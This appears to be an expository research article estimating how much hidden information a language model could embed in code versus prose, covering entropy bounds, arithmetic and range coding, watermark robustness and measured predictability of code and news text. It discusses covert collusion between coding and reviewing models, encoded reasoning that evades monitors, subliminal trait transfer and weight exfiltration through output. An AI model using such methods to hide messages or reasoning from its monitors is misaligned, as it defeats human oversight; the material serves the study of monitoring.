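# How Much Information a Language Model Can Hide in Code Compared with Prose

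## What it means to hide information in a model's output

Steganography means hiding a message inside ordinary-looking output so that others don't notice it. A language model can do this wherever an answer has more than one good wording. For example, "The shop can deliver on Friday" means the same as "The shop is able to deliver on Friday", and the line of code `total = price + tax` computes the same number as `total = tax + price`. If a writer and a reader have agreed beforehand that the first wording of each pair stands for 0 and the second for 1, the sentence and the line of code each give that reader one extra bit, while other readers see only the ordinary meaning.

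A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Ten spots with two equally good wordings each allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. They can identify one of 1,024 prearranged messages, so together they carry ten bits. A spot with four equally good wordings carries two bits, and a spot with k of them carries log₂ k. The payload is the hidden message, measured in bits.

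*On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) describes a general case that includes synonyms, in which many outputs share a meaning or an effect and the writer has to pick one. Software involves many such choices. Programmers who assembled code by hand had to choose an order for saving and restoring a processor's registers (its small internal memory slots). IBM relied on these "birthmarks" in litigation against pirates who had copied the built-in software of its PC-AT computer. The programmers had not hidden a message in the order, but their arbitrary choices carried enough information to help show who wrote the code.

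People check language models largely by reading their answers, their programs, and often the reasoning that comes before an answer, so they can miss a payload hidden in that text. Code has to run and follow a strict grammar, which suggests that it leaves less room for hidden information than prose does. How much less depends on how predictable code and prose are, and describing that precisely requires some probability.

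### Tokens, sampling and entropy

Counting one bit per pair of synonyms overestimates how much a writer can hide without being noticed. Most people write "can" far more often than "is able to", and a text that used the two equally often would look odd to anyone who counted. Anderson and Petitcolas warned that a writer who hides bits in synonyms must not change their frequencies that much. Nobody knows the exact probability that a human author will choose each synonym, but a language model computes these probabilities explicitly.

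A model produces its output one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. The model takes in the prompt and every token so far, and gives each token in its vocabulary a score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. For example, if the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the powers would be 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities would be about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

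A language model normally uses a random-number generator to draw each token, but a hidden message can determine the draw instead. If each token still appears as often as it otherwise would, the text looks like any other text from that model. The cover distribution is the set of probabilities of the model's outputs when it hides nothing. A hidden message is safe from statistical tests to the extent that the outputs carrying it follow the same distribution.

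Entropy measures how much there is to settle. It is the average uncertainty, in bits, about the next choice or about the whole output, given what the observer knows. An outcome with probability p is worth log₂(1/p) bits when it happens, so rare outcomes are worth more, and entropy is the average of this over all the outcomes:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, because each outcome has probability ½ and carries one bit of information. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, heads carries 0.15 bits and tails 3.32, so the entropy is the average, 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits. The entropy falls to 0.08 bits if the coin lands heads 99 times in a hundred, and to zero if it always lands heads. The three toy tokens above have an entropy of 1.20 bits, compared with 1.58 if they were equally likely.

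How much information a word choice can carry depends on how predictable it is. If a writer choosing between two words picks "can" nine times in ten, the choice can carry at most 0.47 bits on average without changing those odds. A closing bracket that a programming language's grammar almost forces can carry very little. The name of a new variable can usually carry more, because there are many possible names.

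The total entropy of an output is the sum of the entropies of its successive draws, provided that each is calculated given the tokens already written. Yan and colleagues measure hiding methods against this total. A simpler measure is bits per token, which is 0.2 for a 40-bit payload in a 200-token answer. Dividing the payload by the total entropy allows a fairer comparison between models, since some choose tokens much more randomly than others. If the total entropy of that answer is 160 bits, the method has used a quarter of it.

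The phrase "given what the observer knows" matters because two observers can have different uncertainty about the same text. If a project's style guide puts the terms of every sum in alphabetical order, then `price + tax` is the only permitted form. A reader who has the guide has no uncertainty about the order, while one who has never seen it would count one bit.

### The prisoners' problem

The standard description of hidden communication is the prisoners' problem, which Gustavus Simmons published in 1984. Two prisoners in separate cells want to plan an escape. All their letters pass through the warden, who reads every one and stops the exchange if he finds anything hidden. Encryption alone doesn't help, because the warden would see that an encrypted letter hides something even if he couldn't read it, so the prisoners have to hide the plan in letters that look innocent.

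According to Anderson and Petitcolas, the story was a ruse to interest academics in a problem that was then classified. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities. The sensors would report, for instance, how many missiles a site held without revealing where they were. Each side therefore had to work out how the other's equipment might send forbidden data without its inspectors noticing.

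Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, gave a one-bit example of hidden communication before extending the idea to digital signatures. Two different ciphertexts decrypt to the same message, and the sender hides a bit by choosing which one to send. An inspector who decrypts the ciphertext finds the message he expected and correctly concludes that the message contains nothing else. Code can hide a bit in the same way. A model can write either `total = tax + price` or `total = price + tax`, and inspecting what the line computes won't reveal the bit because both lines compute the same total.

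The prisoners must share something that the warden doesn't have. It can be a rule, such as using "can" to mean 0, but a rule protects them only until the warden learns it. Since Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883, cryptographers have therefore assumed that the opponent knows the method, and have relied for security only on a key, a secret value that the two parties share. With language models, the sender is a model and the warden is a monitor, the person or program that reads the output and tries to detect or remove hidden information. The monitor may know the model very well, and even run a copy of it, without having the key.

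How much a model can hide depends heavily on what the monitor can do. Some monitors only read the output, and raise an alarm if they detect a payload. Others rewrite everything that passes through, so they don't need to detect anything. Wang and Moulin's *Perfectly Secure Steganography* uses the usual names for these, a passive warden for the first and an active warden, who adds noise, for the second. Wartime postal censors were often active wardens. Anderson and Petitcolas recount that one of them changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, and the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?" The change had kept the telegram's meaning but destroyed its hidden signal, and the reply revealed that the correspondents were using one.

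A censor today can try to remove information hidden in prose by using a paraphraser, a second model that rewrites the output while keeping its meaning. If the output is code, the censor can use a program that converts it to canonical form, so that equivalent outputs are all written in one agreed way. In 1998, Anderson and Petitcolas imagined software authors hiding marks in their choice of equivalent instructions, and pirates scrambling those instructions to erase the marks. A pirate who knows every equivalence the author used may be able to erase the marks completely.

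That argument holds only if the part of the output that carries the message can be separated cleanly from the part that carries the meaning, and often it can't be. A model can also hide information in semantic choices, which change the content of an answer (its algorithm, example or plan) but leave it acceptable. A monitor who rewrites these is replacing the answer, and can do only so much of that before the system stops being useful.

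### Four uses of a hidden signal

The prisoners are a good model for some kinds of hiding in language-model output and a poor one for others. The most benign kind is a watermark, a hidden statistical mark that shows where the output came from. The company that runs the model usually both places the mark and looks for it. Anderson and Petitcolas stressed that everyone may know such marks are in use, so an attacker succeeds by making the mark useless, not merely by noticing it. One bit is enough to record that a particular model wrote the text, while marking each customer's copy separately takes about 20 bits for a million customers. In the 1980s, Margaret Thatcher apparently had word processors encode their identity in the spacing between words so that she could trace leaked cabinet papers.

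Watermarks and secret messages are closely related technically. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024) shows that a watermark nobody can detect without the key also provides a way to send hidden messages.

The second use is a message to another model, and the prisoner analogy fits it well. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) describe it as one model embedding information in benign-looking text that other models can later decode. The worry is covert collusion. For example, a model that writes code and a model that reviews it could coordinate through the code while a human reads every line. Both models need a shared convention, and how they would get one is a question for anyone who thinks the danger is near.

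Anwar and colleagues distinguish steganography from encoded reasoning, in which a model's visible text carries intermediate steps of its reasoning in a form that readers do not understand. In encoded reasoning, the sender and receiver are the same model, so there is little need to agree on a code in advance. The text can also look odd, which strictly speaking is a failure in steganography, and still keep a monitor from understanding the reasoning. Anwar and colleagues reproduce a strangely worded passage of reasoning from OpenAI's model o3, and they could not tell whether it was harmless or an attempt at encoding.

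Encoded reasoning also lacks a usable cover distribution, a model of what clean reasoning looks like. Building one would require traces known to hide nothing, and identifying those requires the test that is missing. Normal reasoning also differs between models and training methods, so a sample from one may mislead about another. Anwar and colleagues therefore define hidden content by its usefulness. They call a text steganographic if it improves decisions more for a reader who can decode it than for a reader of similar ability who cannot. The verdict depends on the second reader and the task, which seems right, since one monitor may miss a code that another can easily read.

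The last use barely resembles a message. In *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), a "teacher" model that preferred owls generated sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. In the 2026 *Nature* version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the traits also include broadly misaligned behaviour. How general the effect is remains in dispute. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Nobody composes or decodes a message here. The receiver is a training process and the payload is a disposition, so it is not obvious how to count the payload in bits.

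### Payload, secrecy and survival

Anyone who hides information wants a large payload that stays secret and survives rewriting. Yan and colleagues sort methods by these three aims, which they call efficiency, security and robustness. Wang and Moulin add fidelity, which means that the carrier must stay close to what it would have been without the hidden payload. For a language model, this means roughly that the answer must still be good.

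These aims conflict. Writing every hidden bit five times lets it survive changes to two of the copies, but cuts the payload by four-fifths. Spreading a bit over several choices disturbs the statistics of the text less, but Anderson and Petitcolas point out that it also helps a monitor who adds noise, because there are more places where a change can corrupt the bit. Secrecy also gets harder as the volume of output grows, because a monitor who sees more of it can better estimate what is normal.

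The table illustrates the conflict for a text with 100 independent two-way choices. The sender must use each wording with exactly its ordinary probability, and shares a key with the receiver. Each figure is the highest average per hundred choices that any encoding method could achieve over long texts.

| Ordinary odds of the two wordings | What the monitor does | Largest payload |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | only reads | 100 bits |
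| 90 to 10 | only reads | 47 bits |
| 50 to 50 | swaps one wording in ten, at random | 53 bits |
| 90 to 10 | swaps one wording in ten, at random | 21 bits |
| either | writes every pair the same way | 0 bits |

If the wordings split 90 to 10 and the monitor never counts how often each one appears, the sender can ignore the odds and again hide 100 bits. When the wordings split evenly, the sender can match the odds and still hide 100 bits. This agrees with Wang and Moulin's result that perfect secrecy does not reduce the payload when all cover symbols are equally likely and all changes count equally.

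Capacity is the largest payload that an output can carry under stated conditions of secrecy, quality and interference. Wang and Moulin compute it only after fixing how far the sender may alter the carrier, how far the warden may then alter it, and how closely the result must match innocent text. The same hundred choices have a capacity of 100 bits, 21 bits or zero depending on the conditions, so a capacity figure for code or prose is meaningless without them.

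## How entropy limits what can be hidden

If the probabilities of a model's outputs must stay exactly as they were, the average hidden payload can't exceed the entropy of the output. For example, a hundred choices that each split 90 to 10 have a total entropy of 47 bits, so they can hide at most 47 bits on average from a monitor who only reads the output.

The proof is short. Call the message M, the output Y and the shared key K, and let M be m random bits that have nothing to do with the key. The receiver can work out M from Y and K together. Before the output arrives she is uncertain about all m bits, and afterwards about none, so the output has supplied m bits of information. It can't supply more than its own entropy:

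m = I(M; Y | K) ≤ H(Y | K) ≤ H(Y)

Here the mutual information I(M; Y | K) measures how much seeing Y reduces the uncertainty about M for someone who has K. The last step holds because knowing the key can't, on average, make the output harder to predict. Secrecy requires Y to have the same distribution as ordinary output, so H(Y) is the entropy of the cover distribution.

The bound holds for both prose and code, and a sender can get very close to it. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) gives a perfectly secure method for sources in which each symbol depends on at most a fixed number of earlier ones. As the sender uses longer blocks, the payload per symbol approaches the entropy of the source. The sender doesn't need to know the probabilities, only a limit on how many earlier symbols affect the next one.

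Long blocks matter because a single choice carries much less hidden information than its entropy allows. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) shows that every perfectly secure method amounts to a coupling, which is a joint distribution of messages and outputs that leaves the probabilities of each unchanged. Suppose the message is one random bit and the output is a choice between "can" (90 per cent) and "is able to" (10 per cent). The best coupling sends "can" for every 0, and for a 1 it sends "is able to" one time in five. Both wordings keep their usual probabilities, but the receiver nearly always sees "can" and learns little from it. She gains 0.11 bits on average, less than a quarter of the choice's 0.47 bits of entropy.

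### Arithmetic coding

Arithmetic coding gets around this by spreading the whole message over the whole text. It began as a way to compress data, turning text with known probabilities into as few bits as possible. Running it backwards turns random bits into text. Ziegler, Deng and Rush combined it with a large language model in *Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2019).

For example, suppose a toy model has two tokens and at every step writes A with probability 0.75 and B with probability 0.25, so each token has an entropy of 0.81 bits. To hide the message 1011, the sender reads it as the binary fraction 0.1011, which is 11/16, or 0.6875, and marks that point on a line from 0 to 1. The sender gives A the first three-quarters of the line and B the rest, writes the token whose segment contains the point, then divides that segment in the same proportions and repeats.

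| Step | Segment for A | Segment for B | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.75 | 0.75 to 1 | A |
| 2 | 0 to 0.5625 | 0.5625 to 0.75 | B |
| 3 | 0.5625 to 0.7031 | 0.7031 to 0.75 | A |
| 4 | 0.5625 to 0.6680 | 0.6680 to 0.7031 | B |

The receiver runs the same model, makes the same divisions and arrives at the segment from 0.6680 to 0.7031. Of the sixteen possible four-bit messages, only 11/16 lies there, so she reads 1011.

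The width of the last segment is the probability of the text ABAB, about 0.035. Narrowing a line down to a fraction p of its length takes log₂(1/p) bits, here 4.8. The less likely a token is, the more it narrows the segment and the more bits it carries. The entropy is the average of log₂(1/p) over all texts, so a thousand tokens from this model carry about 811 bits.

*Shifting-Merging* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that methods that extract whole bits from each token hide less. In the toy model, A is worth 0.42 bits and B is worth 2. Rounding down to whole bits reduces A to zero, so the average falls to 0.5 bits per token. Arithmetic coding carries the fractions forward instead.

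It also nearly preserves the model's probabilities. A long random message is equally likely to fall anywhere on the line, so it falls in A's segment three-quarters of the time. Near the end of a message, the probabilities no longer match the model's. After A and B in the toy example, only 9/16, 10/16 and 11/16 remain possible, and all three lie in A's segment. The third token is then always A, although the model would write B a quarter of the time. In a longer message, this distortion affects only the last few tokens, but someone who collects many messages might notice it.

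### Cachin's measure of secrecy

How much they would notice is a question about two probability distributions. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the monitor's job as a statistical test. The monitor sees a text and has to decide whether it came from P_C, the distribution of innocent texts, or P_S, the distribution of texts with a message inside. Cachin measures secrecy by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them:

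D(P_C‖P_S) = Σ P_C(x) log₂ (P_C(x) / P_S(x))

The logarithm is the evidence, in bits, that text x is innocent, and the divergence is the average of that evidence over innocent texts. The divergence is zero only if the distributions are identical. In that case, reading the text does not help the monitor guess, and Cachin calls the system perfectly secure.

Suppose two wordings normally occur with 90-to-10 odds, but a sender uses them equally often. Each choice then carries a full bit, 0.53 bits more than the entropy of the original odds. The divergence between the original odds and the sender's is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), which is also 0.53 bits. This divergence measures the average evidence of a hidden message in each choice. Over a long text, the chance that a good test misses the message halves about every two choices.

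Cachin also shows that any monitor that never accuses an innocent writer has at least a 2^−D chance of missing a hidden message, where D is the divergence in bits. With a divergence of 0.1 bits, the monitor misses at least 93 per cent of messages. Running the text through another program first doesn't help, because processing can't increase the divergence.

When Ziegler and colleagues ran arithmetic coding on the unmodified 345-million-parameter GPT-2, they measured a divergence of 4 × 10⁻⁸ nats, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸ bits, between the resulting texts and GPT-2's own output, not human writing. The match to GPT-2 was closest at around 4 bits per word. But when people judged whether a sentence could plausibly continue a news article, the sentences passed for human ones only at 1 bit per word. To reach that rate, they lowered the temperature, which makes the most likely tokens even more likely.

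How well a message can be hidden therefore depends on what the monitor regards as normal. In Cachin's extreme case, innocent messages are random bits, so an encrypted message is perfectly secure by his measure, but no warden would let prisoners send each other random bits.

How much a sender can hide also depends on the monitor's test. *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (Harmsen and Pearlman, 2008), which treats capacity as a property of the channel and the detector together, gives the example of a detector that raises an alarm when more than half the bits in a string are 1s. Of the sixteen four-bit strings, eleven pass. A sender who knows the rule can choose freely among those eleven and hide log₂ 11, or about 3.5, bits, even if the ordinary source nearly always produces 0000. The entropy bound is the limit when the monitor might apply any test.

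### Predictable tokens and min-entropy

In a mostly predictable ten-token passage, nine tokens might each split 99 to 1 between two options, with 0.08 bits of entropy each, while the tenth is an even choice among four, with 2 bits. The passage has 2.7 bits in total, compared with 20 bits for ten even four-way choices. At these rates, a 40-bit payload needs about 147 tokens of the predictable text but only 20 of the other. Nearly three-quarters of the entropy in the predictable text comes from one token in ten, so average length is a poor guide to capacity without the number of open choices, which has to be measured for real code.

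The 2.7 bits are also an average that few individual texts match. A token with probability 0.99 carries 0.014 bits when it appears, while its rare alternative carries 6.6 bits. In 91 texts out of 100, all nine predictable tokens take their likely form, and the text carries only 2.1 bits. The other texts carry at least 8.8 bits. A sender who has a deadline, or only one short answer to write, therefore can't count on hiding 2.7 bits.

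Some methods can't reach the average even over long texts. Their limit is the min-entropy, which depends only on the likeliest outcome:

H∞ = −log₂ p_max

For an even four-way choice, the min-entropy and the entropy are both 2 bits. For the 99-to-1 token, the min-entropy is 0.014 bits and the entropy is 0.08. The gap is much wider if a programmer names a loop variable `i` half the time and otherwise picks evenly among 1,024 other names. The entropy is then 6 bits, but the min-entropy is only 1 bit, because `i` has a probability of one half.

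Min-entropy limits senders who can draw samples from a source but can't see its probabilities. *Upper and Lower Bounds on Black-Box Steganography* (Dedić, Itkis and colleagues, 2008) studies this case. The sender keeps drawing outputs until one encodes the right bits under the shared key. If she hides four bits in each variable name, `i` can encode only one of the sixteen possible patterns. But if `i` normally appears half the time, it has to keep doing so to look normal, so she will often have to send it when she needs a different pattern, and the receiver will read the wrong bits. In the paper's scheme, the chance of failure is about 2^(w−h) for w bits per output and a min-entropy of h, so w has to stay well below h.

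Sending w bits per output also takes about 2^w draws, or about a million for 20 bits. Dedić and colleagues prove that no secure and reliable method of this kind can use far fewer draws, so the number must grow exponentially with the payload per output.

*Efficient Steganography with Provable Security Guarantees* (Kiayias, Raekow and colleagues, 2009) describes a scheme that draws at most twice for each hidden bit and accepts some errors rather than drawing again. Each bit is correct with a probability of at least ½ + ¼(1 − 2^−h), where h is the source's min-entropy in bits. For a very unpredictable source, this minimum approaches 75 per cent, and an error-correcting code then needs five or six outputs for each reliable bit. With one bit of min-entropy, the minimum is 62.5 per cent and the code needs about 22 outputs. With the 99-to-1 token, the minimum is 50.25 per cent, barely above chance.

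### How much of the entropy secure schemes use

A sender who can read a language model's probabilities doesn't have these problems, and recent schemes come very close to the entropy bound. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (Yan and Murawaki, 2026) presents the closest. It adapts range coding, a relative of arithmetic coding, and removes the distortion that appears as the segments get small. Yan and Murawaki prove that each token keeps exactly the probability the model gave it, so the KL divergence is zero. The proof assumes truly random numbers. In practice the two parties stretch a short key with a pseudorandom generator, and secrecy holds against any monitor without the computing power to break the generator.

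The table gives Yan and Murawaki's results for GPT-2 and Bai and colleagues' results for three later models. Discop, SparSamp and ShiMer are other schemes that preserve the model's probabilities. Discop appears twice, with and without sorting the tokens by probability first, because sorting makes it far more efficient.

| Model | Scheme | Entropy, bits per token | Payload, bits per token | Share used |
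|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Discop, unsorted | 5.90 | 2.31 | 39% |
| GPT-2 | Discop, sorted | 5.86 | 5.58 | 95% |
| GPT-2 | SparSamp | 5.93 | 5.74 | 97% |
| GPT-2 | range coding | 5.93 | 5.93 | 99.98% |
| ChatGLM2 | ShiMer | 1.74 | 1.71 | 98% |
| Llama 2 | ShiMer | 2.41 | 2.37 | 98% |
| Mistral | ShiMer | 1.60 | 1.40 | 87% |

Yan and Murawaki generated 1,000 texts for each scheme, hiding a 128-bit message in each text. Their figure stayed close to 100 per cent for messages from 32 to 8,192 bits. They support this result with experiments and an approximate argument, not a rigorous proof.

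Plain arithmetic coding used 99.8 per cent of the entropy in the same tests, so the newer scheme's advantage is secrecy. Arithmetic coding had an average divergence of about 0.002 bits per token, which adds up to two bits over a thousand tokens, or about 46 of these short messages. Under Cachin's bound, a monitor who makes no false accusations could then catch at most three-quarters of such senders. Ziegler and colleagues measured a far smaller divergence, probably because the two tests differed in message length and numerical precision.

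With efficiency this high, the entropy of the model matters more than the choice of scheme. A 200-token text from GPT-2 could carry nearly 1,200 bits, and one from Mistral about 280. Part of the difference comes from the test settings, since Bai and colleagues let their models choose only among the 100 most likely tokens, while Yan and Murawaki allowed the whole vocabulary. But under the same settings, Bai and colleagues found lower entropy in Mistral than in the older Llama 2, and every scheme they tested used a smaller share of Mistral's entropy than of Llama 2's. They expect entropy to keep falling as models improve, which would leave less room for this kind of hiding, at least where the monitor knows the model's probabilities.

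### Whose uncertainty counts

The monitor often doesn't know them, and the bound has to use the monitor's uncertainty. Cachin's model includes this by letting every probability depend on outside events that all parties know about, such as the news or the local weather. For example, a letter about heavy rain is more suspicious in a drought than in a wet week.

A model at temperature zero always picks the token with the highest score, so anyone who runs the same model on the same prompt can predict the entire output. Relative to that person, the output has zero entropy. Now suppose the prompt contains a confidential yes-or-no fact, and the model writes "can" if the answer is yes and "is able to" if it is no. A monitor who hasn't seen the prompt can't predict which wording the model will use, and neither looks odd to him. The model therefore hides one bit in the output without making any random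 choice.

A model can't hide information in an answer if the monitor knows the only acceptable one. If a question asks for 7 × 8 as a bare number, the monitor can reject anything other than 56, whatever key or coding method the model uses. The same would be true of a program if the monitor knew the one permitted way to write it, down to the names and the spacing.

Most monitors fall somewhere between these cases, and learning more helps them. For example, a verifier who knows the model, the prompt and the random seed (the number that starts the random-number generator) can generate the output again and compare. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) explains that some uncertainty remains because rounding errors and the timing of operations on the chips slightly change the computed probabilities from run to run, so a fixed seed can occasionally give a different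 token.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) puts this remainder at about 0.1 bits per token, compared with the 1.6 to 5.9 bits in the table above. That is very little for one answer, but 200,000 processors that each produce 2,000 tokens a second could together leak 40 megabits a second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that the cluster runs at full capacity and the attacker controls every output. Fixing the hardware, the software and the number of requests processed together can already make many systems reproducible to the last bit, which would remove this remainder.

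Replay detects tampering with the sampling, but it doesn't detect a model that has itself learned to signal the confidential fact through its choice of wording. In that case, the second run will produce the same signal as the first, so the two outputs will match.

### What surviving edits costs

All these payloads depend on the text reaching the receiver unchanged. With arithmetic coding, a single altered token usually prevents her from decoding the hidden message. She picks the wrong segment for that token, and she also gets the later divisions wrong because the model's probabilities depend on the earlier text.

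Redundancy can protect the message, but the room left for the message shrinks steeply as the number of edits grows. A hundred choices, each between two equally likely options, can still carry 53 bits when an editor flips 10 per cent of them at random. They carry 19 bits at 25 per cent, 3 bits at 40 per cent and none at 50 per cent. Keeping the message secret can reduce this capacity but not increase it, since Wang and Moulin show that the capacity of perfectly secure steganography never exceeds that of the corresponding watermarking problem, which doesn't require secrecy. Harmsen and Pearlman add that edits made before the monitor reads the text can cause it to flag a carefully disguised output.

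*Provably Robust and Secure Steganography in Asymmetric Resource Scenario* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) shows that a hidden message can survive random changes to a small part of the text if each bit of the message is encoded across many token choices.

Watermarks take this trade much further, because a watermark may need to convey only that it is present. It was unclear how little entropy this requires in text whose tokens are mostly predictable. For a model with a large vocabulary, the scheme in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* needs many tokens whose entropy grows with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. In *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) lower the requirement to one bit per token. They prove that an undetectable watermark can survive random substitutions at any fixed rate below one half, provided that some constant fraction of the tokens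 in a long enough stretch each carry at least one bit, meaning that the model gave each of those tokens a probability of one half or less.

Their analysis shows that a weak signal is enough. At a token that carries one bit, the mark matches the key at least 62.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. If one token in five carries that much, the whole text agrees with the key about 52.5 per cent of the time. An error-correcting code can detect this small bias if the text is long enough. Random substitutions weaken the bias without removing it, because tokens unrelated to the mark already matched the key only by chance, and replacing them doesn't change that.

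The result rests on two assumptions. The first is that the editor can decide in advance how to replace each word in the vocabulary, say with a synonym or a black bar, but can't choose where the replacements fall or adapt them to the context. The second is the cryptographic assumption that learning parity with noise is hard even for attackers with a great deal of computing time. In that problem, the attacker has to recover secret bits from many sums of them, some of which are wrong.

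Surviving random deletions as well requires the further assumption that the errors are spread evenly through the text. Mazor and colleagues doubt that this holds for real text. Stock phrases create long runs of predictable tokens, and a user can create more by asking for an emoji after every word and then deleting the emojis.

An editor who chooses the changes deliberately can do more damage. Mazor and colleagues consider a text of 2L tokens, each "Zero" or "One" with equal probability, and let an editor change up to L of them. For any target text and its exact opposite, the original differs from exactly one of the two at each position. The differences add up to 2L, so at least one of the two is within L changes, and the editor can reach at least half of all possible texts. With four tokens and two changes, 11 of the 16 texts are within reach. If the watermark survived every such edit, the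 detector would have to flag all of those texts, and so would flag a random text at least half the time. A detector with that many false alarms is useless, so a useful detector's watermark can always be removed by changing at most half the tokens.

This argument depends on each token having only one bit of entropy. Mazor and colleagues note that an earlier scheme by Golowich and Moitra survives deliberate edits to nearly all the tokens but needs far more entropy per token. At the other extreme, if the prompt dictates the output word for word, no scheme can mark it, because any change would show and an unchanged text is the same with or without the mark.

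## How predictable code and prose are, measured

When a language model predicts text it didn't generate, a byte of program code holds about 40 to 65 per cent as much uncertainty as a byte of news, according to Uncheatable Eval's *LLM Compression Leaderboard (Base Model)* in November 2026. The project collects text from roughly the past week or two, including news articles, research papers and new projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, so that released models can't have been trained on it. It tests only base models, which have been trained to predict text but not further trained to be assistants.

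Each score is the text's compressed size as a percentage of its original size. Arithmetic coding stores text that the model predicts well in little space. The table gives the scores of gemma-4-31B, a Google model that has the best average on the leaderboard.

| Text | Compressed size | Bits per 1,000 bytes |
|---|---|---|
| C++ code | 3.08% | 247 |
| JavaScript code | 4.20% | 336 |
| Python code | 4.73% | 379 |
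| Mathematics papers on arXiv | 6.31% | 505 |
| English Wikipedia | 6.93% | 554 |
| BBC news | 7.53% | 602 |
| GitHub markdown, mostly documentation | 9.10% | 728 |
| Fan fiction | 9.13% | 730 |

An uncompressed text of 1,000 bytes takes up 8,000 bits, so one per cent is 80 bits, and the 3.084 per cent for C++ comes to 247 bits. The conversion factor in UncheatableEval's published code confirms the unit. It divides the model's loss by ln 2, which turns natural-logarithm units (nats) into bits, then divides by the eight bits in a byte and multiplies by 100. The blogger rlrs, in *Quantifying LLM Base Model Quality through Compression*, writes out the same formula:

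C = 100 × S / (8 × B × ln 2)

Here S is the sum of −ln p over all tokens, and B is the number of bytes. Dividing by bytes matters because models split text into tokens differently, so their bits per token are hard to compare.

An older measurement of prose gives a similar result. In *LLMZip* (2023), LLaMA-7B compressed a cleaned extract of Wikipedia to 0.71 bits per character. On the leaderboard, its successor Llama 2 7B scores 7.91 per cent on English Wikipedia, or 0.63 bits per byte.

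All these figures are cross-entropies. Cross-entropy is the average number of bits a model needs to encode text written by someone else. If P is the true distribution of the text and Q is the model's, the cross-entropy is the entropy of the text plus the KL divergence between the two:

H(P, Q) = H(P) + D(P‖Q)

The divergence is never negative, so cross-entropy is an upper bound on the entropy of the text, as *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) explains. A worse predictor gives a looser bound. According to *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), the ordinary compression program gzip reduces most text to about 33 per cent of its size, while language models compress familiar kinds of text to about 10 per cent.

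For every model on the leaderboard, C++ is the easiest to predict, followed by Python, BBC news and fan fiction. The gap between code and prose is wider for larger models. From the smallest Qwen2.5 model listed (0.5 billion parameters) to the largest (32 billion), the figure for C++ falls by 37 per cent and the figure for news by 23 per cent.

### The entropy of a model's own answers

The leaderboard measures how well models predict text written mostly by people, without seeing the request that led to it. A hidden message in a model's answer has to fit within the entropy of that answer, which can be higher or lower than the leaderboard figure.

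Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, gave base models the first 128 tokens of a Wikipedia passage, a story or a solution to a programming-contest problem, and let the models continue. The entropy per token rose as the models' continuations grew longer, while the cross-entropy on the human continuations stayed level or fell slightly. The leaderboard's figures may therefore be too low for long texts by base models.

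Their explanation is that a model sometimes writes a token that was rare in its training data, and the odd context then makes all its later predictions less certain. Rare tokens make up less of code than of prose. The frequency of the r-th most common token fell roughly as 1/r in the prose and as 1/r^1.5 in the code. The excess entropy also shrank faster with model size in code. By their fitted curves, a tenfold increase in model size leaves about half the excess in code and nearly 90 per cent of it in prose.

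Chat models are base models that have been trained to follow requests, a step called instruction tuning. Cao and colleagues found that this tuning lowers entropy. In the largest models, the entropy of the output fell below the cross-entropy on human text. Lowering the temperature also reduced entropy. Both changes made the models worse at predicting human writing because they concentrated probability on fewer continuations. The size of the effect varied between model families.

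Knowing the request removes more uncertainty, since a reader who knows what a program should do can rule out most other programs. In *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Code via Approximated Task Conditioning*, Ashkenazi, Brenner and colleagues (2025) measured mean token entropy with and without the request, using answers by people and models to simple Python problems and short-story prompts. Without the request, human and machine-written code had similar entropies, while human and machine-written stories were easier to tell apart. Including the request made the difference clearer for both code and stories. Ashkenazi and colleagues suggest that once a model knows the purpose of a piece of code, most of its remaining uncertainty is about style.

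A monitor who never saw the request can often guess it from the code, so withholding the prompt hides less than it may seem to. Ashkenazi and colleagues asked a model to describe the task a program seemed to solve, then measured the program's entropy given that description. They scored how well entropy separated human-written from machine-written code on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. For the Python problems, the average score rose from 56 without a task description to 92 with one guessed description.

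*Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) reports the entropy of models' output when they were told to act as expert programmers of graphics chips and return only code. When two of the models wrote a routine for one standard calculation, their mean entropy ranged from 0.05 to 0.24 per token across six ways of programming the chips. Even if these figures are in nats, the highest is only 0.35 bits, far below the 1.6 to 2.4 bits that Bai and colleagues measured in ordinary text. The gap between code and prose may therefore be much wider in models' own output than on the leaderboard. The comparison is rough, because the models and settings differ and a standard routine allows fewer choices than, say, a new website.

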